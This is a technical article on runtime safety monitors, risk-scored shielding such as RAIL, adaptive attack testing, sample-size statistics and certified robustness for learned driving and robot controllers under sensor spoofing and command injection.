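The *Simplex* design lets a vehicle use a fast learned policy that has no safety guarantee. A monitor keeps the policy in control as long as a simple backup controller, which engineers have verified, could still recover from the resulting state. Otherwise, the monitor switches to the backup. The states from which the backup can recover form its *region of attraction*.

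In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that switches between a learned controller and a backup for a pendulum that a motor keeps upright. The monitor calculates an instability index that is 0 at the balance point and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable region. It switches to the backup when the index reaches 1 and back to the learned controller when the index falls to 0.1. The gap between the thresholds prevents constant switching.

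They also built a small rover whose learned policy drives along a corridor. As an obstacle gets closer, a monitor limits the rover's speed to 1.5 and then 1 metre per second. In the zone closest to the obstacle, the rover stops, and a person must acknowledge the stop before the policy can drive again. The monitor runs in an isolated part of the computer, which software on the policy's side cannot change.

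In a simulated attack, Nesti and colleagues doubled the policy's speed commands to as much as 2 metres per second. The monitor lowered them near the walls, and the rover finished the course without a safety stop. When someone threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. These demonstrations show that the monitor can contain bad commands, but it relies entirely on the lidar, so a phantom obstacle in the innermost zone would stop the rover until a person intervened.

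The monitor also has to look far enough ahead. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026), a delivery robot had to stay within 1 metre of its path while a fault reversed its turning command. In simulations with the exact equations of motion, looking one control step (0.05 seconds) ahead kept the robot within the limit in all 4,000 runs. On the real robot, the same look-ahead allowed errors of up to 11 metres. With 0.5 seconds, the robot broke the limit three times in 129 interventions by the backup. With 0.75 seconds, it stayed within the limit in all 70 interventions, but a longer look-ahead also makes the backup take over sooner. The experiments included faulty commands but no false observations, so they do not show what happens when the monitor has the wrong position for the robot.

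A backup can also be a learned policy. In *Automatically Learning Fallback Strategies with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning in Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios*, Lecerf, Yemdji Tchassi and colleagues (2022) trained several policies for the same task and penalised each new one for following a path similar to an earlier policy's. At a left turn, for example, a car can pass ahead of the oncoming vehicles or slow down and pass between them. If something makes one strategy unreliable, the other may still work. But such a backup lacks a verified region of attraction, so a Simplex monitor has no proven point at which to hand over control.

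Jäger and colleagues prefer switching between two controllers over blending their commands, because a mixture of two safe commands can be unsafe. If one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the average of their commands sends the vehicle straight into it. RAIL nevertheless blends commands, which makes its test results important.

### RAIL: three warning signs and one score

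RAIL, the system that Wasif and colleagues published in January 2026, checks three cues ten times a second. Each is a number between 0 and 1:

$$r_1 = \sigma\!\left(\frac{|\kappa_{\text{plan}}-\kappa_{\text{exec}}|}{\kappa_{\max}}\right), \qquad r_2 = \exp\!\left(-\frac{g}{\tau v}\right), \qquad r_3 = \sigma\!\left(\frac{D-\mu_D}{\delta_D}\right)$$

The curvature cue r₁ compares how sharply the planned path bends with how sharply the car is turning, so false steering commands raise it. The time-to-collision cue r₂ rises as the gap g to the nearest threat shrinks or the closing speed v grows, and τ sets the time scale. The observation-shift cue r₃ measures how unusual the 72 lidar distances are compared with clean data. D is their statistical distance from that data, and μ_D and δ_D centre and scale it. The S-shaped function σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1.

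RAIL combines the cues into an intrusion risk score:

$$\text{IRS} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{3}(1-w_i r_i), \qquad w = (0.3,\ 0.4,\ 0.3)$$

RAIL intervenes when the score exceeds 0.3. Cues of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give a score of 1 − 0.85 × 0.92 × 0.97 = 0.24, so the policy drives normally. Cues of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 give 1 − 0.85 × 0.68 × 0.73 = 0.58, so RAIL intervenes.

Wasif and colleagues interpret the score as the probability that at least one cue indicates danger, but the weights are inconsistent with this, since the score is only 0.71 even when all three cues equal 1. A curvature or observation-shift cue of 1 on its own gives exactly 0.3, which does not exceed the threshold. Only the time-to-collision cue can trigger a response alone, and it must exceed 0.75 to do so. Ferreira and Fallahi use the same kind of formula to combine overlapping sensors, but state that it is not a probability model and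 that common causes need separate treatment.

A single phantom car raises both the time-to-collision cue, because an obstacle seems close, and the observation-shift cue, because the lidar pattern looks odd. The odd pattern is a reason to doubt that the obstacle is real, but it increases the alarm score.

(The published curvature formula also needs a correction. The standard S-shaped curve equals 0.5 at zero, so perfect steering would already contribute 0.15 to the score. That is the average total score the paper reports for whole episodes, so the code presumably uses a shifted curve.)

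### Blending in a safer command

When the score passes the threshold, RAIL picks a *shield*, a simple rule that produces a safer command, and blends it with the policy's:

$$u = (1-\alpha)\,a + \alpha\,\tilde a$$

Here a is the policy's command, ã is the shield's, and α is the shield's share of control, which grows with the score. If the policy commands acceleration at 1 m/s² and the shield commands braking at 3 m/s², the car holds its speed when α = 0.25 and brakes at 2 m/s² when α = 0.75. RAIL smooths the score and limits how quickly commands can change, which avoids jerks but delays the response.

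The shields include a steering guard, a bias towards braking and a speed cap. RAIL learns which one suits which cues, using a *contextual bandit*, a learner that tries options and remembers what worked in similar conditions. Each shield k has a set of weights θ_k, and RAIL selects it with probability

$$p(k) = \frac{e^{\theta_k\cdot c}}{\sum_i e^{\theta_i\cdot c}}$$

where c is the list of three cues. If the scores θ·c for the speed cap, braking bias and steering guard are 2, 1 and 0, RAIL chooses them with probabilities of about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. A shield earns a point if no human takes over within a set time, minus a small charge for how much it changed the policy's command. Because the bandit receives the cues separately, it can learn to treat an obstacle with an odd lidar pattern differently from an ordinary one, which the single score can't do.

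The driving policy learns with SAC. Its reward includes penalties for safety violations and human takeovers, and a term that favours low-risk driving, though the paper gives no formula for any of them. SAC also trains more often on steps with takeovers or high risk scores. A takeover penalty can leave the car immobile, as happened in Li and colleagues' work, and hazards that the person misses incur no takeover penalty.

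### RAIL under attack

Wasif and colleagues tested two attacks in MetaDrive, each lasting 5 seconds and recurring every 30 seconds. Network injection added an error of up to half the full range to the steering or acceleration command. LiDAR spoofing showed a phantom obstacle 4 metres ahead. They compared RAIL with PPO and with HACO (developed by Li and colleagues) and HAIM (from the *HAIM-DRL* paper), which both learn from human drivers. The table gives the share of episodes in which the car reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road.

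| Method | No attack | Network injection | LiDAR spoofing |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.67 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| HACO | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| HAIM | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| RAIL | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.80 |

RAIL's success rate is 6 points higher than HAIM's under injection and 3 points higher under spoofing. These leads could be due to chance, since RAIL's success rate without an attack varied by 7 points between training runs and the attack results come without standard deviations. The differences in human takeovers and attack success are larger.

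| Method | Injection: takeover rate | Injection: attack success rate | Spoofing: takeover rate | Spoofing: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| HACO | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| HAIM | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| RAIL | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.11 |

Compared with HAIM, RAIL roughly halves both rates under injection. But some of these figures cannot describe the same runs. An episode can't both reach its goal without a crash and end in one, so the success rate and the attack success rate should add up to at most 1. Under injection, they add up to 1.33 for HACO, 1.27 for HAIM and 1.02 for RAIL. The paper defines attack success both as a crash or road departure within 3 seconds after a burst and as any attacked episode that ends that way, but neither definition explains a sum above 1. RAIL ranks first on every measure under attack, but the size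 of its advantage is uncertain.

The injected error may also be easier to contain than a real one, because it enters before RAIL's safety layer and blending reduces it. At α = 0.6, only 40 per cent of an error in the policy's command remains. An error added after the safety layer would keep its full effect.

The phantom, which appears 4 metres ahead, is unusual too. At RAIL's average speed of 22.8 km/h and maximum braking of 4 metres per second squared, the car needs 5 metres to stop, so it could not avoid a real stationary object that appeared at that distance. A phantom this close is also hard to create.

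### Which parts of RAIL matter

Wasif and colleagues also removed or simplified parts of RAIL one at a time. Violations are counted per episode.

| Version | Success rate | Violations | Average speed (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete RAIL | 0.85 | 0.75 | 22.8 |
| No curvature cue | 0.78 | 0.80 | 22.7 |
| No time-to-collision cue | 0.67 | 1.02 | 22.5 |
| No observation-shift cue | 0.83 | 0.77 | 23.3 |
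| Fixed choice of shield | 0.79 | 1.10 | 19.7 |
| Equal weights | 0.81 | 0.79 | 20.4 |
| No penalty for using shields | 0.74 | 0.72 | 16.6 |

The time-to-collision cue and the learned choice of shield matter most. Without a penalty for using shields, the car relies on them too much and slows by about a quarter. When the cues are weighted equally, any one of them alone can trigger a response, which may explain why that version is also slower.

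The values for complete RAIL are the same as in the test without attacks, so these comparisons evidently describe ordinary driving and give little evidence about which parts help under attack. The observation-shift cue seems almost unnecessary here because it is meant to detect false lidar readings, and there were none.

### The missing hard-stop test

No study appears to have compared a hard stop with a graded response under the same attack. Wasif and colleagues contrast RAIL with an "all-or-nothing fail-safe" but did not test one. Brettin and colleagues measured rear-end crashes after a hard stop in remote-driving simulations, but they did not simulate an attack or an alternative in which the vehicle kept driving.

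RAIL's measures would also make such a comparison unfair. A car that stopped safely and stayed there would have a success rate of zero, because it would never reach its goal. It would probably also have a very low attack success rate, because that measure does not count a blocked road. MetaDrive's background traffic would also favor stopping, because its vehicles follow a standard car-following model that normally has no reaction delay, so they would hit a car that stopped suddenly less often than human drivers would.

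A useful test would apply the same attacks to hard stops and continued driving, give following drivers realistic reaction times, and count crashes from every side. It would also include false alarms and record how long the car blocks the road.

### When each response makes sense

Until someone runs that test, the choice rests on what the car can still trust and how much time it has.

| Response | Preferable when | What it depends on |
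|---|---|---|
| Hard stop | A collision ahead seems imminent, or the car can no longer follow its lane | Brakes the attacker cannot reach |
| Planned stop | A second check confirms the attack and a shoulder or exit is close | Trustworthy steering and lane position until the car gets there |
| Backup controller | The attack affects the policy or sensors that the backup does not use | A monitor with independent readings |
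| Graded response | The alarm is weak or unconfirmed and there is room to slow down | Repeated checks and a time limit |
| Human takeover | The car has stopped or is moving slowly | A connection and a view of the road outside the attacker's control |

Human takeover is a poor first defence against attacks as fast as those in Wu and colleagues' steering tests. A person is more useful once the car has stopped, to decide whether it should move again.

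The choice between a hard stop and a graded response often depends on distance. Suppose a car is travelling at 25 metres per second when its sensors indicate a stationary vehicle ahead. Full braking at 8 metres per second squared stops the car in 39 metres. If it first brakes gently at 2 metres per second squared for one second while it checks whether the vehicle is real, it needs 57 metres. Beyond 57 metres, the car can check first and still stop in time. Between 39 and 57 metres, only immediate full braking avoids a collision if the vehicle is real. Closer than 39 metres, the car would hit a real vehicle either way, but full braking would reduce the impact speed.

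## Deciding whether the controller is safe enough to deploy

No published study compares a hard stop with continued driving under the same attack, so whoever decides whether to accept a controller has to ask for that comparison. The test report should include it, along with several figures that research papers often omit.

### What the test report should contain

| Figure | How to report it | Mistake it prevents |
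|---|---|---|
| Performance without an attack | Task success, speed and false alarms | Accepting a car that is safe under attack but barely drives |
| Safety cost | Per run and per step, with the share of runs that ended early | Treating a short run that ended in a crash as a safe one |
| Task success under attack | At several strengths, including one above the training strength | Missing a sudden collapse just beyond the tested range |
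| Human takeovers | Number per run, and what would have happened without them | Crediting the controller with crashes that a person prevented |
| Time to recover | From the end of the attack to a normal gap, lane position and speed | Averaging only over the runs that recovered |

The tester should measure all of these for the defended controller, the same policy without its defence, and a hard stop. If the undefended policy also survives the attack, the attack was too weak to test the defence. Comparing the defended controller with the hard stop shows whether continuing to drive is worth the risk.

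Each run should also have exactly one outcome, such as a completed trip, a safe stop, a blocked road, a takeover or a crash. The outcome rates then add up to 100 per cent, unlike RAIL's success and attack success rates.

### When one figure misleads

Evaluating a controller requires both its reward and its number of violations. Counting only violations would rank a parked car first, because it never breaks a speed limit. Reward alone can also mislead, as in Car-Run, where the attack raised both the reward and the number of violations.

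*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple remedy for buyers who can run a policy but not inspect it. A run counts as a failure if the robot does not complete its task or its safety cost exceeds a budget. The table gives the paper's results for a simulated car that has to reach a goal, as percentages of 10,000 runs. TRPO, like CPO, is a learning algorithm that limits the size of each policy change.

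| Policy | Task failed | Cost over budget | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.0 | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| PPO with random sensor noise | 80.7 | 13.8 | 83.7 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.1 | 3.7 | 13.7 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 1.6 | 3.0 | 4.6 |

PPO is perfect on task success alone. It also looks safer on cost alone when noise corrupts its sensors, but only because it then rarely completes the task. The TRPO-Lagrangian policy would pass a 5 per cent limit on either kind of failure separately, but it narrowly fails that limit on both combined once the test allows for chance.

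Whether the controller passes also depends on the cost budget for each run. The designers trained the Lagrangian policies to an average cost of 25, but a run failed the test only if its cost exceeded 100. Lowering the budget to 25 per run raises the upper limit on the TRPO-Lagrangian car's failure rate, averaged over nine mild disturbance settings, from 5 to 46 per cent. A policy can meet an average limit even if many of its runs exceed it, so the buyer should set the budget for a single run before seeing any results.

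### Attackers that know the defence

Suppose a detector raises an alarm when the speed reading jumps by more than 2 metres per second. It catches an attacker who doesn't know this threshold and adds 5 metres per second at once. But an attacker who knows the threshold can add 0.2 metres per second at each step and reach the same error after 25 steps, or two and a half seconds, without triggering the alarm. Testing against only the first attacker would overstate how well the detector works.

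This has happened to real defences. Demontis and colleagues describe one that its designers tested only against random changes, and another, defensive distillation, that later work showed to be ineffective. An *adaptive* test gives the attacker full knowledge of the defence:

1. Freeze the whole controller, including the state estimator, detector, safety filter and backup.
2. Give the attacker access to all of it, including the alarm thresholds and the rules for switching to the backup.
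3. Train several new attackers from scratch against the frozen controller until their success stops rising.
4. Choose the most harmful attacker and measure its success on fresh runs, since it may have looked strongest partly by luck.

Some attackers should earn their reward for collisions and others for needless stops, because an attacker may want either.

The results also need to be checked for weak attacks. In another of GS and colleagues' tasks, a robot trained with TRPO-Lagrangian failed in 2.9 per cent of runs without disturbance. Random sensor noise of size 0.05 raised this to 25.2 per cent, but an "adversarial" disturbance of size 0.06, which used no information about the policy, left it at 2.9 per cent. A capable attacker with a limit of 0.06 could copy the random noise, so either the two scales differ or the attack was far from the worst case, and passing it is poor evidence of security.

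The test should include some types of attack that were held back from training. Retraining the attacker is not enough if it can still make only the kind of error that the policy trained on. In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, each defence did best against the attack it was designed for. For a policy trained on small errors at every step, the held-back attacks could be slow drift, replay, a phantom car and command injection. The supplier shouldn't know which types the tester will hold back, or they may end up in the training data.

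### How many runs are enough

If the true crash rate is p, the chance of no crash in N independent runs is (1 − p)^N. Setting this chance to 5 per cent gives the highest crash rate that a clean result leaves open at 95 per cent confidence:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/N}$$

If a car completes 50 attacked runs without a crash, the 95 per cent upper confidence limit on its crash rate is 5.8 per cent. A car that crashes in an average of one attacked run out of 18 would still complete all 50 without a crash about 6 per cent of the time. Lowering the limit to 1 per cent takes 299 runs without a crash, and lowering it to 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

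A few failures need not mean rejection, but they do require more runs. GS and colleagues calculate how many it takes to show a failure rate of at most 5 per cent with 90 per cent confidence:

| Failures seen | Runs needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 45 |
| 1 | 77 |
| 5 | 184 |
| 10 | 306 |

The tester must fix the number of runs in advance, because adding runs until the controller passes gives an unsafe one many chances to pass by luck. The runs must also be independent, so 50 attacks at one junction in the same traffic provide far less evidence than 50 independent runs.

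Testing at several attack strengths makes it more likely that at least one result is misleading by chance. The usual correction divides the permitted error among the tests. With five strengths and 95 per cent confidence overall, each test needs 99 per cent confidence, and 50 runs without a crash then cannot rule out a crash rate of 8.8 per cent. A similar correction, for nine settings, caused GS and colleagues' TRPO-Lagrangian car to fail. Its upper limit was 5.1 per cent, just above the permitted 5, but would have been about 4.9 without the correction.

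Testing each policy more times does not reduce the uncertainty caused by differences between training runs. Suppose a supplier trains five policies from different random seeds, tests each 500 times, and finds crash rates of 1, 1, 2, 2 and 14 per cent. Pooling all 2,500 tests gives a crash rate of 4 per cent, with an apparent margin of error of less than 1 percentage point either way. But as an estimate of how the training method performs, that average is based on only five results, one per policy, and the margin is about 7 points.

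The relevant margin depends on what the buyer will deploy. If the buyer will deploy one frozen network, the tester should test that network, and the other seeds matter little. If the supplier will retrain the network with every update, each new version needs its own test. GS and colleagues trained one policy per algorithm and task, so their 10,000 runs describe those networks precisely but give little information about the algorithms.

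### Certificates and policy smoothing

A *certificate* is a proof that a result holds for every attack in a stated set, so it can rule out attacks that nobody tried, which testing can't do. The best-known certification method for reinforcement learning comes from *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021), and it adds random noise to every observation before the policy receives it.

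The noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. If it is wide compared with the attacker's error, noisy true readings and noisy false readings look much alike, so the attack can't change the policy's behaviour much. Suppose the policy achieves some result, such as a reward above a threshold, in at least a share p of noisy runs without an attack. Under attack, the probability of that result is at least

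$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big), \qquad B^2 = \sum_t \lVert\delta_t\rVert_2^2$$

Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, δ_t is the error the attacker introduces at step t, and B is the limit on the total error over the run. If p is 95 per cent, the guarantee falls to 74 per cent when B equals σ and to 36 per cent when B is twice σ. The guarantee holds even if the attacker adapts to everything that has happened so far.

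Because B covers the whole run, the guarantee gets weaker as runs get longer. With B = 0.2, an attacker who spreads the error evenly can add 0.063 to each step of a ten-step run but only 0.012 to each step of a 300-step run. Kumar and colleagues found that their certificates did not scale to a full game of Pong. In a version that ended after one point and in a pole-balancing task, the guaranteed reward was higher than the reward an undefended policy earned under an actual attack.

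They also attacked the smoothed policies, which performed much better than the proven minimum. They could not tell whether that minimum was too conservative or the attack too weak. Any defence that survives its tests may have faced only weak attacks, but the proven minimum for the smoothed policies would still hold if someone found a stronger attack.

Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023) later obtained tighter bounds in *ReCePS* and extended them to other measures of the error, including the number of altered actions.

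### What newer certificates cost

The noise needed for the proof also lowers the policy's performance. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (Wang, Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports that the guaranteed return is well below the same policy's return without noise, and drops quickly to zero as the permitted error grows. Their training method rewards the policy for withstanding larger errors and raises the guaranteed return by up to a factor of two. It works only for policies that choose from a list of actions, so it would not directly suit continuous steering or braking.

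*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) studies agents that must find routes around one another. Smoothing their policies with σ = 0.10 lowered the success rate without an attack to about 65 per cent. The paper therefore recommends deploying the policies without smoothing and using the certificate only to check how steadily they respond. A buyer should ask which version the certificate covers, because a proof for the smoothed policy does not apply to the unsmoothed one.

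In September 2026, Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, replaced the average return R with a measure that gives bad runs more weight:

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta R}\big] \approx \mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\beta}{2}\operatorname{Var}[R], \qquad \beta < 0$$

A more negative β means more risk aversion. Policies trained with moderate risk aversion generally had higher guaranteed returns, especially against large errors, but too much risk aversion lowered them. In a simulated lunar landing, the guaranteed return rose as β went from −0.3 to −0.7 and fell at −0.8.

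A machine-maintenance task suggests why. The cautious policy repairs the machine earlier, so a slightly wrong reading of its condition is less likely to change the decision. An overly cautious policy wastes money on needless repairs. The derivation assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation. Kumar and colleagues proved that this is the worst case for their bound, but the newer paper makes the same assumption for a different objective without proving that it is the worst case there.

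### Certifying safety instead of reward

These certificates all concern reward or the stability of actions, and a policy can earn its guaranteed reward and still crash. But Kumar and colleagues' theorem holds for any yes-or-no result, so a tester could apply it to "no crash in this run". If a smoothed policy avoids a crash in 99.9 per cent of noisy runs, an attack with B equal to σ cannot reduce this below 98.2 per cent. The guaranteed limit on the crash rate is then 1.8 per cent, which is 18 times the rate without an attack. Establishing the 99.9 per cent figure alone takes about 3,000 runs without a crash.

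Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, took a more direct route for simulated driving. One network estimates the positions of other cars from an image, and another chooses an action from those positions. Starting from a known scene, the method works as follows:

1. Choose a limit ε on the change to each pixel.
2. Calculate which actions any permitted image could cause.
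3. Simulate each of those actions and repeat from the scenes that follow.
4. Reject this ε if any branch reaches an unsafe state. Otherwise, try a larger one.

The method finds an ε such that the car is provably safe over the period checked if no attack exceeds ε. Five possible actions over 15 steps allow about 30 billion sequences, but the method explored fewer than one in 100,000 of them because most small changes to an image don't change the controller's action.

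The proof covers a single starting scene and 5, 10 or 15 steps. It also needs a simulator in which the same action always has the same effect, so it does not cover other drivers who react unpredictably. The policies were trained against changes of one to three brightness levels out of 255 in each pixel. Neither ordinary training nor standard adversarial training produced a policy with a meaningful certificate. The most consistent results came from training both the position estimates and the final decisions to withstand an attack.

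TCRL's worst-case cost critic is a trained network that produces an estimate, so it can't certify safety as a proof would. It can still guide training or help a tester find dangerous cases.

### Why a phantom car falls outside the proof

A phantom car changes many pixels by far more than three brightness levels, so the image certificate does not cover it. The certificate for a policy that receives distances does not cover it either.

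Suppose a sensor has a range of 200 metres and the designers divide every distance by 200. If a phantom makes the nearest car appear at 18 metres instead of 100, the reading changes by 0.41. Over 32 steps, the total error is 0.41 × √32, or 2.3. With p at 95 per cent, policy smoothing would need σ = 1.4 to guarantee even a 50 per cent chance of the desired result. That is noise with a standard deviation of about 280 metres, more than the sensor's entire range. No policy could drive on such readings, so p would be far below 95 per cent.

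The certificate is valid in this case, but it covers only small errors. A buyer who is worried about phantom objects needs tests that include them, or a proof that allows for any false reading from a limited number of sensors.

### From the simulator to the vehicle

When Demontis and colleagues surveyed the field around 2022, they knew of no defence that anyone had tested on a real vehicle or a realistic driving task. Researchers have since run more hardware tests, but these support some claims much better than others.

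| Claim | Hardware evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers can create false readings | Tests with real vehicles, cameras and lidar | How often attacks work in varied traffic |
| False readings can make a learned policy unsafe | Trials on a small wheeled robot, with readings altered in software | Whether a physical attack can cause the same readings |
| A recovery system can keep a vehicle safe | SpecGuard's trials on a drone and a rover | Cars, and informed attackers |
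| A secure filter can return a vehicle to safety | Flights with a quadcopter | Independent sensors and traffic |
| A backup can contain bad commands | Trials on a rover and a delivery robot | False readings sent to the monitor |
| Adversarial training prevents driving collisions | None for IGCARL or CARRL | Real sensors, vehicle dynamics and traffic |

ARMOR and RAIL also have only simulated results.

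Testing one component can overstate or understate the risk to the whole system. Demontis and colleagues cite work showing that fooling an object detector may not change the output of a vehicle's complete detection system. A policy that copes with false distances may still fail because the braking command arrives late. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* that good results for one model do not show that the whole system behaves safely, because information can be lost or distorted between components. They recommend combining tests, proofs for the parts where proof is possible, and monitoring during operation.

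Developers can find some of these problems before building a vehicle. GS and colleagues' TRPO-Lagrangian car tolerated some random variation in its physical properties but was unreliable when its commands took effect late. Any acceptance test should include such delays, since real computers and actuators always add some.

Hardware tests are still necessary because the simulator may be wrong about something nobody thought to vary. The delivery robot's backup controller passed every simulated run but failed on the real robot with the same settings. One such failure is enough to reject a claim that the controller is safe, but successful runs are much weaker evidence because few teams can do thousands of attacked runs on a real vehicle.

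A few vehicle tests are therefore most useful for checking the simulator. The tester can run the same software-altered readings in the simulator and in the vehicle, using a closed track and a soft target for the vehicle, and compare the smallest gap each time. If the gap is 6 metres in the simulator but only 4 on the track, every simulated run with a smallest gap under 2 metres is a possible crash, and the tester has to recount the failures.
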